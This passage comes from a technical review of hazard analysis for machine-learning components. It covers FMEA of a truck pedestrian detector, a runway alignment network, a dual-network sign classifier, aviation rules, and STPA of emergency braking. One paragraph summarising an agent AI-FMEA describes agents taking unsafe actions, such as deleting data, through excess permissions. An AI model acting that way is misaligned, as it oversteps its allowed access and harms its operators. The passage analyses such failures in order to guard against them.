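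| Severity | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Occurrence | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Detection | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Risk priority number | 240 | 450 | 120 |
| Control | Representative sampling | Label cleaning | Independent test set |

An auditor can't check a requirement for "representative sampling", because a team could claim it for almost any dataset. The requirement should instead state how many night drives the training set must contain. Suppose the detector misses 8% of people at night after training on 50 night drives, 5.7% after 100 and 4% after 200. If the trend continues, reaching 3% would take about 360 drives. The requirement could be "at least 360 separate night drives, each with at least one person on the hard shoulder". An auditor can count the drives, but the 3% limit has to come from another analysis, such as a fault tree.

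For labelling, a natural requirement is that a second person relabels a sample without seeing the first labels. The team has to sample whole images, because a sample of existing labels would not include anyone the first labeller missed. If the second labeller finds about 3,000 people and the first labelled all of them, the team can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 person in 1,000 is missing from the labels. This assumes that omissions are independent and that the second labeller finds everyone.

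Neither assumption holds for the people changing tyres. If both labellers follow the same instructions, both leave out anyone kneeling, which is a common-cause failure. Even a perfect second labeller might not be enough, because if kneeling people make up 1 in 2,000 of the people in the images, the labels could omit every one of them and still meet the limit of 1 in 1,000.

The labelling row therefore needs two more requirements. The instructions must cover every posture and situation on the hazard list, and someone who works from that list rather than the instructions must check a separate sample of people beside stopped vehicles. Both requirements depend on somebody having thought to include kneeling people on the hazard list.

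The evaluation row leads to the rule that no drive may supply images to both the training set and the test set, which a short program can check. If a team records ten images a second and picks a tenth of them at random for testing, about 99% of the test images will have a neighbour in the training set, taken a tenth of a second earlier or later. Because neighbouring video frames are so similar, the detector could score well by memorising training images. The same rule must apply to the subsets used in step 6, or they will not reveal that the model fits its training data too closely.

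In a few rows, a requirement on the component does imply a numerical limit. Torc lists poor synchronisation between cameras, radar and laser scanners as a problem when data enter storage. A truck at 100 km/h travels 28 m per second, so if an image and a laser scan are 50 milliseconds apart, the measured distance to a stationary person is wrong by 1.4 m. If the detector's requirements allow 0.3 m for this error, the recordings must be no more than about 11 milliseconds apart. As in the valet parking study, geometry gives a limit on position errors but not on missed people.

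### What the ratings mean for a labelling error

According to Torc, severity ratings come from the FMEA of the whole system. For a pedestrian detector, most failures in training can lead to a death, so most rows get a 9 or 10. The order of the rows then depends almost entirely on the occurrence and detection ratings, which are harder to define.

In a factory, occurrence can mean the share of parts with a defect. For the omitted kneeling people, a team could base the occurrence rating on any of several counts. Suppose the scale assigns a rating of 10 to a rate of 1 in 10, 5 to 1 in 2,000 and 4 to 1 in 10,000, and the detection rating is 9.

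| What the team counts | Frequency | Occurrence | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets with faulty instructions | 1 in 10 | 10 | 900 |
| People missing from the labels | 1 in 2,000 | 5 | 450 |
| Trips on which the truck meets a kneeling person | 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 360 |

All three counts describe the same mistake. The first suits a process FMEA best because it measures how often the cause arises, but few companies have produced enough datasets to estimate that frequency. For AI in medical devices, Quality Digest proposes another measure, which treats a validation accuracy of 94% as a failure rate of about 6%. Because that figure describes the finished model, it would give every cause in the table the same occurrence rating and could not help a team decide which step to improve.

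The detection rating is just as ambiguous. A team might rate the final test of the detector a 2, meaning a good control, because it exposes most poor models. But if the test labels follow the same faulty instructions, the test won't count missed kneeling people as errors, and the rating for this cause should be close to 10. With an occurrence of 5, changing the detection rating from 2 to 10 raises the risk priority number from 100 to 500.

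Error analysis might still reveal the problem, but only if the team examines false positives as well as missed people. If the detector reports a kneeling person, the test counts the report as a false positive, and anyone who looks at the image will see that the label is wrong.

In corrections to the car industry's handbook, AIAG (2020) assigns a detection rating of 7 to new, unproven test methods in a design FMEA. Many checks on learned components would fit that description. A team that applied the same principle to its training process would have to justify any rating below 7 with evidence that the check works. For example, it could remove 100 labels on purpose and count how many of the missing labels the reviewers notice.

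Nobody appears to have published a test of how closely two teams agree when they rate the same training process. Schmitt and colleagues report ambiguities in applying the three usual ratings to machine learning, and they introduced tailored criteria for each. This supports the suspicion that two teams using the original template could rank the same rows differently.

### Ratings in a real company

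Perreault and Gallegos took four rows from the FMEAs of a medical device maker. One concerns an algorithm with AI elements that draws boundaries around structures in live video. A wrong boundary could lead the user to misread the result, so the team rated its severity 10. It rated occurrence and detection 3 each, giving a risk priority number of 90, below the common action threshold of 100.

These ratings had little basis. The row lists no measure to prevent the failure, and the only control to detect it was system testing, which could not do so until the company had trained the algorithm. The stated cause, that the algorithm "cannot accurately identify boundaries in image", nearly repeats the failure mode. Training required a carefully selected set of video clips, and the project fell behind schedule because nobody could predict when the algorithm would be good enough. A row on missing or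 badly labelled clips, as in the ML FMEA, would have been more useful to the developers.

Another row shows the effect of a wrong detection rating. The company planned an image stabilisation feature that might overload the processor and crash the system. The team rated severity 8, occurrence 5 and detection 1, because it expected tests with extreme images to catch the problem. The product of the ratings was 40, and the team accepted the risk. The tests proved ineffective, and the company had to correct the fault in a later release. With a detection rating of 10, the product would have been 400.

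A third team called its row a "paperwork exercise", because it was reusing proven software and knew in advance that no action would follow. Perreault and Gallegos suggest limiting FMEA to parts that are new to the organisation, unique or difficult to reuse. The ML FMEA template could also lead to form-filling, because it lists failure modes and controls before anyone has looked at the project. A team could apply Perreault and Gallegos's suggestion by leaving out steps that have not changed since its last model, but an unchanged step may not suit the new data.

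### Evidence of use

Torc's 2025 paper was conceptual and left a demonstration to future work. By June 2025, the company had spent several months trying the method on one of its own models and was inviting other organisations to compare experiences. In 2026, Schmitt and colleagues presented applications to autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots, and described the method as mature and proven in practice.

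No published measurement appears to support a claim about the ML FMEA's effect on safety. A company could fairly easily count the labelling errors, overlapping test images and late corrections in projects with and without it. It would be harder to show that the method reduces missed pedestrians, because teams that adopt it may also be more careful in other ways.

### What a safety case gains

The ML FMEA does not limit how often the finished model may fail. Two teams could complete all eleven steps with equal care and obtain detectors that miss 2% and 8% of people, because one had a better camera or an easier task. One of Torc's controls for deployment is to set performance thresholds that the model must meet, but the method does not supply their values. Pai's limit of one missed sign image in ten would be one such threshold.

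Seifert acknowledged this when someone at the event asked how to judge whether a control is rigorous enough. He said the answer must come from the hazard analysis of the system, not from the FMEA. For example, if a system may fail at most ten times in a billion hours, he suggested using that limit to calculate the targets for checking a set of images.

He gave no formula for this calculation. It would require knowing how labelling errors change the model's miss rate, which a team can find out only by experiment. The team could delete 1%, 2% and 5% of the labels, retrain the model each time and measure the miss rate. It would still need to work out how often a miss leads to an accident.

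Pennar distinguished two kinds of evidence that a safety case can use to show that a learned component is safe enough. The first is test results from simulation, closed tracks and public roads. The second, which includes the ML FMEA, is evidence that the component was developed by a sound process. The test results also depend on that process, since they mean little if the test images came from the same drives as the training images.

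Torc says the template also gives developers and safety assessors a common vocabulary, and that after a failure on the road they can go back through the table to look for the step that caused it. The company also claims that the template can support an argument that developers worked with "the highest level of rigor". A completed table is weak evidence for that, and an assessor would need the records behind it, such as the count of night drives, the results of the second labelling and the output of the program that compares training and test drives.

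### An FMEA for tools, people and agents

The eleven steps produce a model, but many newer AI systems also search documents, keep a memory and operate other software. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, September 2026) proposes an AI-FMEA for such systems. It sorts failures into four levels: technical components, the loop in which an agent plans and acts, the agent's conduct, and networks of agents with their governance. A summary table lists twelve failure modes with causes, warning signs and controls. For example, an agent may take an unsafe action because it has more permissions than it needs. An attempt to delete data would be a warning sign, and the controls include fewer permissions and an independent check before each action. The analysis also covers people who trust the system too readily or do not know when to pass a problem on. The table has no severity,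 occurrence or detection ratings, and Pan and colleagues warn that incident reports cannot yield failure rates without a record of how much the system was used. They also advise against multiplying the reliabilities of several agents unless evidence supports independence, because agents that run on the same model tend to fail together.

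## A runway alignment system: requirements for the highest assurance level

Engineers usually guard against catastrophic failures by adding redundant parts, but learned models that share a design or training data tend to fail together. This problem is greatest at level A, the strictest development assurance level. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, which the FAA published in July 2026, describes a hypothetical level A system that steers an aircraft to the runway centre line after touchdown. Paul, Prince and colleagues, engineers from the GE companies, derive requirements for the system's neural networks from its hazards. The FAA sponsored the work, but the paper includes a notice that it is not FAA policy.

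The study contains a functional hazard assessment, like the one for the aircraft braking system. Paul and colleagues leave the next step, the system safety assessment, to later work, so they publish no fault tree or failure probabilities. They list as an open question how to quantify a learned model's failure probability as engineers do for a sensor. Pai tackled this problem for the braking system.

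### Three cameras and one trained network

The aircraft has one camera on its nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own perception unit, made up of an input filter and a neural network. The filter blocks images that are unlike the training data. From each remaining image, the network calculates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line and its heading (its angle to the centre line). The flight management system, a computer that normally guides the aircraft along its route, receives the results from all three units, calculates a correction and passes it to the autopilot.

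A pilot can override the autopilot in one variant, and no human supervises it in the other. Paul and colleagues assumed level A for both because they wanted a harder test of their method than the level D system they had used before.

The study uses an existing network and a public dataset from Stanford University. Pre-processing crops each image and shrinks it to a grid of 8 by 16 brightness values. The 179,327 training images and 26,396 test images come from a flight simulator and show a single runway, filmed from the right wing of a Cessna. The dataset's title describes it as a taxi dataset, so its creators probably recorded it at taxiing speed, but the system has to work just after touchdown. The study does not describe networks for the nose and left-wing cameras, which film the centre line from other positions.

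### From steering failures to network failures

Paul and colleagues consider loss and undetected malfunction at three levels and rate all six failure conditions catastrophic.

| Level | Loss | Undetected malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | No lateral steering | Incorrect lateral steering |
| The three perception units together | No correction data from any unit | Hazardously misleading correction data |
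| Network | Out-of-distribution input: the filter blocks the image, so the network produces no output | Robustness failure: the network gives a wrong output for a slightly distorted image |

The table can be read upwards. If a slightly tilted image causes the network to report the wrong heading, the flight management system may receive misleading data and steer the aircraft off the runway. An out-of-distribution input differs in kind from the training data. The study's examples of causes are a sensor update, a new calibration and a change of processor. The filter blocks such inputs, and if it does so in all three units, the aircraft has no correction data and cannot steer itself.

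To address robustness failures, Paul and colleagues require the training data to include altered copies of images (augmentation) that cover "all known non-adversarial input parameter variations" able to affect the output under foreseeable operating conditions. They rely on the filter to handle out-of-distribution inputs. The network's main requirement applies only when the network receives a filtered image, but no requirement specifies which images the filter must block or how reliably it must block them.

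Neither measure is enough when an image is ordinary but new to the network. Paul and colleagues point out that a network can always give a wrong output for such an image, and that the perception unit cannot detect the error. They therefore use three units and require the flight management system to announce a failure when all three inputs disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

The augmentation requirement has the same weakness as "representative sampling" in the trucking company's FMEA. An auditor cannot check that a dataset covers all known variations without a list of them, and the requirement does not limit the network's error on any of them. A checkable version might require the team to rotate each image by up to 2° in either direction and the network to keep its heading error below half a degree. Paul and colleagues call their requirement notional and treat its quality as outside the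 study's scope.

### Intent, correctness and innocuity

Conventional software standards require engineers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it. Nobody can do this for a neural network, because no particular part of it corresponds to a particular requirement. The FAA and NASA are therefore considering an alternative route to approval based on the overarching properties, three properties that Michael Holloway of NASA defined in 2019. Engineers argue that a product has all three. The table shows the role of the safety assessment in each argument in the GE study.

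| Property | Claim | Role of the safety assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The written requirements correctly and completely capture the desired behaviour | Failure conditions lead to additional requirements, such as data augmentation |
| Correctness | The implementation meets the requirements under foreseeable operating conditions | The requirements connect test results, such as accuracy and robustness, to hazards |
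| Innocuity | Anything in the implementation that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable impact | The assessment identifies the component's failure conditions, and each needs a mitigation |

Each argument has a claim and a set of premises, and engineers must support every premise with evidence. For intent, the premises cover the training data as well as the written requirements, because a network learns its detailed behaviour from the data. For correctness, verifiers must check the finished network using data its developers have not seen. Conventional parts, such as the autopilot, can still follow the existing standards.

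Innocuity is the hardest property to show for a neural network. In ordinary software, an engineer can look for code that no requirement calls for and either remove it or show that it is harmless. Paul and colleagues instead require the safety assessment to identify every failure condition of the learned component. A requirement on the component or on a later part of the system must mitigate each one. They argue that no part of the network can then have an unacceptable impact.

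The logic is valid, but its conclusion depends on a complete list of failure conditions. Paul and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that completeness is hard to prove mathematically, and they also say that their own list is not exhaustive. An FMEA or a fault tree has the same limitation, but a missing entry there leaves one hazard untreated, whereas here it removes the basis for claiming that the whole network is harmless.

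The study sets out what engineers would have to show for each property but does not supply the evidence. Producing that evidence for this network would be a large task, because its test images come from the same simulator, runway and wing as its training images.

### A correct heading is not enough

The system requirement in the study is to compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway's centre line during approach and landing. The network has the same requirement, applied to filtered images. Neither requirement covers sideways position, although the network calculates it and the aircraft needs it. An aircraft rolling parallel to the centre line but 12 m to the left has a heading error of zero. A perception unit that output only this angle would meet the requirement, and the aircraft could continue along the edge of the runway.

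This is a failure of intent, because the written requirements do not cover all the desired behaviour. It is easy to correct, but it shows that a catastrophic rating and a formal argument structure do not by themselves produce complete requirements. The team also encoded its requirements in a formal language, which can help software find contradictions but can't show that the aircraft's position matters.

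The requirements also do not state how accurate the heading must be, so a network that is wrong by 10° would still meet a requirement to "compute" an angle. Geometry could supply a limit, as it did for valet parking. In an invented example, an aircraft rolls along the runway at 60 knots (31 m/s). An uncorrected heading error of 1° moves it sideways by about 0.54 m each second. If the aircraft may drift no more than 2 m during an error lasting 5 seconds, the heading error must stay below about 0.74°. An hourly safety objective would then determine how often the network may exceed this limit.

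The published test results show why such limits should also specify the lighting. The table gives the squared error, which combines the errors in position and heading. Paul and colleagues chose the network in the last row.

| Training images | Error on morning, afternoon and overcast images | Error on night images |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 to 4.7 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.3 to 3.9 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 1.2 to 3.9 | 78.5 |
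| Night | 58.1 to 71.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 2.7 to 3.7 | 15.7 |

Training on all four conditions helps a great deal, but the chosen network's squared error is still four to six times as high at night as by day, so its typical error is about 2 to 2.4 times as high. Night images make up a quarter of the test set but account for about 62% of the total squared error. The score adds squared metres to squared degrees, so a reader cannot work out from it how far from the centre line the network would place the aircraft.

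More night images might not solve the problem, since the network trained only on night images did worse at night than the one trained on everything. Paul and colleagues take the results as evidence that the chosen network generalises across conditions, but acknowledge that it performs much worse at night. They set no maximum error for day or night, so nobody can say whether the network is good enough for either.

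### When the networks agree on a wrong answer

The alarm in the flight management system detects only disagreement between the three networks. If all three report that the aircraft is 5 m left of the centre line when it is on the line, the alarm stays silent and the aircraft steers to the right. Using three cameras protects against a cracked lens or a dirty window, but they all film the same runway, so darkness or old paint marks beside the real centre line could mislead all three networks in the same way.

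The study does not specify how the flight management system chooses between conflicting answers. Suppose it follows any two units that agree. If one network is wrong, the other two outvote it. If two networks make the same mistake, they outvote the correct one and no alarm sounds. If they make different mistakes, no two units agree, the alarm sounds and the aircraft loses its correction data. Since the hazard assessment rates both misleading data and loss of data as catastrophic, two wrong networks are enough for a catastrophe whether or not they make the same mistake.

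The missing fault tree would show how good each network has to be. For large aeroplanes, regulators expect a catastrophic failure condition to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If each flight lasts two hours and has one landing, that allows about two failures in a billion landings. The following table gives this whole allowance to the perception units, which is generous, and applies the beta-factor model to errors that affect all three networks at once.

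| Share of errors common to all three networks | Permitted errors per network |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 39,000 landings |
| 1% | 1 in 5 million landings |
| 10% | 1 in 50 million landings |
| All | 1 in 500 million landings |

If errors are fully independent, each network can be wrong on up to 1 landing in 39,000. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 116,000 landings without an error, which is difficult but conceivable in simulation. If only 1% of errors are common to all three networks, demonstrating the required error rate with the same confidence takes about 15 million landings per network. The last row may be the most realistic if the three units run identical networks and the cameras show nearly the same scene.

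The study's functional diagram shows the flight management system combining the networks' outputs with data from other sensors. Comparing those outputs with an accurate satellite position, for example, could expose a mistake that all three networks share. This would be a more valuable safeguard than a fourth camera, but none of the study's requirements include it.

The wording of the alarm requirement leaves other gaps. The networks' outputs are continuous numbers, so three units will practically never agree exactly, and the requirement needs a tolerance to define disagreement. It also needs a cycle time. With a heading error of 2°, the aircraft in the earlier example drifts 1.1 m each second. At ten cycles a second, it would drift 1.1 m before the alarm, but at one cycle a second, the rate of the training images, it would drift almost 11 m, and the edge of the runway is only 15 m from the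 centre line. Because the ten cycles must be consecutive, the alarm never sounds if any two units happen to agree in every tenth cycle.

The requirement only makes the flight management system announce the failure. A pilot who hears the alarm can take over, but in the variant without human supervision, the announcement has no effect unless another requirement specifies what the aircraft does next.

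### Turning misleading data into lost data

An input filter changes the kind of failure. Suppose fog on 1 landing in 1,000 makes the images from all three cameras so unusual that the networks would give wrong answers. Perfect filters would keep this misleading data from the flight management system, but the system would then receive no data on those landings. The hazard assessment rates both conditions catastrophic, so by those ratings the filters have not reduced the risk.

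They do help if only one camera is affected, because the system can continue with the other two. They also help if a pilot is ready to take over, since missing data are easier to notice than a plausible wrong number. If that makes lost data less dangerous, however, the hazard assessment should rate the two conditions differently when a pilot is present, but it doesn't distinguish between the supervised and unsupervised variants.

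Some of the study's examples would affect all three units. If a maintenance team installs the same sensor update on every camera, all three filters may start to block images on the next landing. One remedy is to require the team to update one unit at a time and compare it with the others before updating the next.

A filter needs limits on both the misleading images it lets through and the good images it blocks, because a filter that blocks everything would meet the first limit but leave the aircraft without guidance on every landing. Paul and colleagues say it is an open question how to define an abnormal input when the range of possible images is so large.

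An unsupervised aircraft also needs a backup for when the filters block all three images. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), another FAA research report, examines run-time assurance, in which a monitor hands control to a simpler, trusted function if the learned one behaves incorrectly. With such a backup, an AND gate in the fault tree would join the loss of camera data with the failure of the backup. The backup would reduce the risk considerably if it did not depend on cameras.

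### Two dissimilar networks for level C

*Runway Sign Classifier*, a 2023 study of a sign classifier for taxiing aircraft, covers independence in much more depth, although its target was only level C. Two different networks detect signs in the same camera's images, and a safety monitor compares the type and position of the sign that each network reports. If the two reports differ too much, the monitor marks the output as invalid. The team argues that each network then needs to meet only level D for the whole system to reach level C.

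Eight requirements cover the two networks and the monitor. The team made the networks different in several ways:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, which finds and classifies signs in one stage | Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them |
| Layers in the main part | 19 | 50 |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |
| Training images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |

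Different people implemented the networks, and the requirements also specify different hardware and testers. The GE study sets no such requirements for its three units, although Paul and colleagues say they chose redundancy only as a simple example of how to catch a wrong answer.

These differences make some shared errors less likely. For example, a programming mistake in one software library should not affect both networks. But both networks have the same data requirements, which specify images from three airports, in four kinds of weather and at four times of day. The requirements cover only signs 10 to 16 m away, whereas the braking system's network had to find signs up to 85 m away. Neither network is required to train on more distant signs, so both could miss the same one.

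The team measured how closely the two networks' positions agreed by dividing the area where their boxes overlap by the total area the boxes cover. This gives 1 for identical boxes and 0 for separate ones. The average on the FlightGear test images was 0.66. The published standard deviation of 0.54 must be a mistake, because values between 0 and 1 with that average cannot have a standard deviation above about 0.47.

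The monitor accepts any overlap of at least 0.32. The team chose this threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, not to limit the risk of a wrong output. A stricter threshold would catch more errors but block more correct outputs, and a safety requirement would have to specify acceptable rates for both missed errors and blocked correct outputs.

Two networks that always make the same mistakes agree perfectly, so agreement between networks is not evidence that their errors are independent. The study does not report how often both networks are wrong together. Suppose that, out of 1,000 signs, the first network misses 50 and the second misses 40. If the misses were independent, both networks would miss about 2 of the same signs. If a test found 20 joint misses, the pair would be failing ten times as often as expected under independence. The monitor would not detect these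 joint misses, because the networks agree when both report no sign.

The case for level C relies heavily on this independence. Of the 23 additional objectives the team analysed, it met 14 directly and tested 4 on the trained networks instead of the final aircraft software. It justified the remaining 5 by the two-network design. These 5 include tracing the network's details to requirements and measuring how thoroughly tests cover it, which nobody knows how to do for a neural network.

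European regulators may not accept the argument. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does not lower a learned component's assurance level merely because it is part of a larger system. If EASA applied this position to redundant networks, each network in the classifier might have to meet level C.

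### Aviation rules in late 2026

No aviation standard yet covers a learned component at level A. The main candidate for lower levels is ARP6983/ED-324, which SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing. Its first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not change in service. The highest permitted level is C, and the two organisations stated in August 2025 that engineers cannot use the standard if the functional hazard assessment calls for a higher level. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, report that the committee has not agreed on initial guidance for levels A and B.

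The publication date has slipped repeatedly. In August 2025, after a first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, the committee was aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gave the third quarter of 2026 as the target. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, still listed the document as a draft, due for publication on 31 December. It gave June 2027 as the target for reports with supporting information and worked examples of the standard's use. Engineers may therefore have the standard for some months before they have the official examples.

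EASA has its own guidance, which applicants can already use in discussions with the agency. It classifies AI by how much a human is involved, a scale separate from the development assurance levels. Level 1 AI assists a person, level 2 AI works with a person who oversees it, and level 3 AI operates with little or no human intervention. The second issue of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, covers levels 1 and 2. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially accept no learned items at development assurance level A or B because there is too little experience with the technology.

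EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and AI level 3, which would include the GE system's unsupervised variant. The concept paper is guidance and does not have the force of regulation.

The regulations are at an earlier stage. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). It sets out general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics in systems that assist people or work with them. Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply this framework to individual areas of aviation. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, but by September EASA had published neither its responses nor the second proposal,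 according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

The United States has started from individual projects rather than general rules. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* dates from August 2024, and the GE study still cites that first version. AIN's *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2024) describes it as a 31-page strategy document. Its core principles include starting with simple, less critical uses and extending them as experience grows, and treating models frozen before deployment separately from those that keep learning in service.

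In the meantime, the FAA settles what evidence each project needs in an issue paper, which records how the applicant will comply with existing rules. Collins Aerospace used this process for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA approved the proposed method of compliance but did not relax the requirements just because the network was one part of a larger program.

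The FAA also has doubts about the draft standard, which concentrates more on the development process than on the finished model. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for a model's precision, behaviour, expected error and sensitivity to small changes in the input, as well as for the completeness of its data and the statistical confidence in its results. The GE requirement to compute a heading specifies neither an expected error nor a level of confidence.

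## A pedestrian detector analysed without failure rates

The runway study did not settle how to assign a failure probability to a learned model. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) avoids that question because it uses no probabilities. *Application of STPA for the Elicitation of Safety Requirements* (Acar-Celik, Cârlan and colleagues, 2022) used it to derive requirements for a learned perception component in a car.

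STPA treats safety as a control problem. People and machines control a process by giving commands and receiving feedback, and accidents happen when a command is wrong, missing or badly timed. This can happen even if every part works as specified. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into five steps, from defining accidents to deriving requirements.

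### STPA step by step

An invented emergency braking system illustrates the steps. A car drives through a town at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). Its camera takes ten images a second, and a learned detector labels the pedestrians and cyclists in each one. A tracker confirms a person once the detector has given them the same label in three consecutive images. A controller then applies the brakes, but the driver can cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator. The driver has to watch the road and can also brake at any time.

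Confirmation takes up to 0.3 seconds, and the brakes need another 0.3 seconds to take effect. The car travels 8.3 m in those 0.6 seconds and then needs 12.1 m to stop at 8 m/s². The detector must therefore start reporting a person while they are still at least 20.4 m away. If braking starts 0.3 seconds too late, the car hits the person at about 29 km/h.

1. The analysts name the losses and hazards. The loss here is the death or injury of a person. One hazard is that the car brakes too late for someone in its path, and another is that it brakes hard for no reason with a lorry close behind.
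2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of commands and feedback. The driver and the braking controller can both command the brakes. The driver gets feedback from the view ahead and the dashboard, while the controller's only information about people comes from the detector and tracker.
3. They check each command for unsafe control actions, using four standard types.
4. They look for scenarios that could lead to each unsafe action. The feedback may be missing, late or wrong, the controller may follow a bad rule, or the brakes may not carry out the command.
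5. They write requirements that prevent these scenarios.

The table applies the third step to the controller's command to brake.

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The controller does not brake for a person in the path |
| Given when it is unsafe | The controller brakes hard for a phantom pedestrian with a lorry close behind |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The controller starts to brake when the person is less than about 16 m away |
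| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The controller releases the brakes before the car has stopped |

The last row leads to an easily overlooked scenario. A detector that has learned from images of whole people may lose a person whose legs drop out of view when the car is 4 m away. The controller then treats the path as clear and releases the brakes. A car that started braking just in time to stop is still travelling at about 29 km/h at that point. The safety requirement is therefore that the controller keep braking until the car has stopped.

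Preventing the unsafe action in one row can also cause the unsafe action in another. For SMIRK, the simulated braking system for pedestrians, Borg and colleagues required the learned component to reject unfamiliar inputs so that the car would not brake unnecessarily. But if the component rejects an image of a real pedestrian in an unusual costume, the result is the unsafe action in the first row. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to software with learned parts, gives a similar example, in which a check on a model's outputs suppresses correct answers. A new safeguard is also a controller, so the analysts have to repeat the steps for it.

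### Late braking analysed in three ways

In a fault tree of the same system, the top event is that the car brakes too late for a person in its path. This happens if the brakes fail, or if the automatic system and the driver both fail to brake in time. The automatic system can fail because the detector reports the person too late, the tracker confirms the person too late, or the controller gives no command. The minimal cut sets are the brake failure alone and three pairs, each combining the driver's failure with a detector, tracker or controller failure.

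Because of the single-event cut set, the car needs two separate brake circuits. The two-event cut sets show that the driver is the only protection against a late detection, so a separate requirement should cover the driver's attention. Engineers could also add a second sensor, so that a collision would require three failures instead of two.

An FMEA of the detector would list five failure modes: it misses a person, reports one late, puts one in the wrong place, gives the wrong label, or reports one who is not there. The third, a wrong position, leads to a limit on position errors. Suppose the controller brakes only for people in the car's path or within half a metre of it. If the detector places someone at the edge of the path more than half a metre too far to the side, the controller does not brake, so the sideways error must stay below half a metre. An FMEA of the camera and computer would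 also list delayed images. If each image takes 0.1 seconds to process, the detector has to report the person when they are 21.8 m away instead of 20.4 m.

STPA yields the requirement to keep braking, as well as requirements for how the parts work together. A startled driver might briefly touch the accelerator and cancel the braking, so the controller should respond only to a longer press. The driver may also be unaware that the detector works badly in dim light, so the dashboard should show when detection is limited.

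In another scenario, someone is pushing a bicycle, and the detector's label for them alternates between pedestrian and cyclist every two images. The tracker restarts its count whenever the label changes, so it never reaches three in a row. The car never brakes, even though the detector finds the person in every image and the tracker follows its rule. The tracker therefore has to keep following a person whose label changes.

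In the next table, "yes" means that the method's questions lead the analyst to the requirement, and "partly" means that the analyst would have to follow a cause or an effect further than usual to reach it.

| Requirement | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector reports a person at least 20.4 m away | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The brakes have two separate circuits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
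| The detector and the driver rarely fail together | Yes | No | Partly |
| The sideways position error stays below half a metre | No | Yes | Partly |
| The tracker keeps a person whose label changes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| The brakes stay on until the car has stopped | No | No | Yes |
| A brief press on the accelerator does not cancel braking | No | No | Yes |

Another team might fill in some cells differently. An experienced fault-tree analyst could ask why the tracker confirms a person late and trace the delay to the changing labels. The methods differ more in what they prompt people to look for than in what they can represent.

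None of the three analyses has yet set a limit on how often the detector may miss someone. The fault tree could provide one if the engineers had a target and a failure rate for the driver. Suppose the car may brake too late for at most 1 in 10,000 people who step into its path, and attentive drivers fail to brake in time for 1 in 50. If the failures are independent and the whole allowance is assigned to the detector, it may report at most 1 person in 200 too late. If drivers come to rely on the system and fail for 1 person in 5, the limit tightens to 1 in 2,000. Engineers can use STPA to identify this reliance and the fault tree to calculate its effect on the requirement.

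### Difficulties with learned components

STPA can show that losing a person at close range would be dangerous, but not whether a particular network loses people at that range. In a master's thesis, Zimmermann (2022) applied STPA to openpilot, Comma AI's open-source driver assistance system, and found the neural network hard to represent in the loss scenarios because it is a black box. For the invented detector, engineers would have to film people at 4 m and count how often the network loses them. They can still use a scenario to decide what to film. Of the 31 papers on STPA and learned systems that Qi and colleagues surveyed, four derived test cases as well as requirements.

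ISO 21448, the standard for harm without a fault, suggests STPA as a way to find functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions. *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF Terminology Mapping and Methodological Extension* points out that STPA was not developed for this purpose. Some terms, such as "loss", have a narrower meaning in STPA than their counterparts in the standard. The standard also requires a systematic analysis of driving scenarios, which the paper adds to STPA. In the example, the four types of unsafe action lead to "the controller brakes too late" but not to conditions such as low sun or dark clothing, so an analyst needs a list of those from another source.

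Qi and colleagues identified two further gaps. Only two of the 31 papers modelled the development process as well as the system in operation, and none examined the inside of the learned model. Their extension, DeepSTPA, addresses both. They tried it on an emergency braking system trained by reinforcement learning to maximise a reward. DeepSTPA treats the developers as controllers too, so a badly designed reward counts as an unsafe control action. If the reward penalised collisions but not needless stops, the trained system might brake far too often.

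The analysis is less convincing when it extends inside the model. One of its "unsafe control actions" is an oversized filter in an image-processing layer, but filter size is a design choice, not a command. The resulting requirements include applying data augmentation and balancing exploration with the use of what the model already knows. These are ordinary good training practice, and an auditor could not tell from them how much augmentation is enough. The runway system's augmentation requirement had the same problem.

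Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA is more effective than STPA, based on a table in which they rate their own method as identifying hazards "comprehensively" and STPA "partially". They do not count the hazards each method found or check whether the additional ones matter. In the same table, they rate the time, cost and difficulty of DeepSTPA as high and those of STPA as low. But even ordinary STPA takes a lot of work and needs experts, according to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*.

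### Which method finds more?

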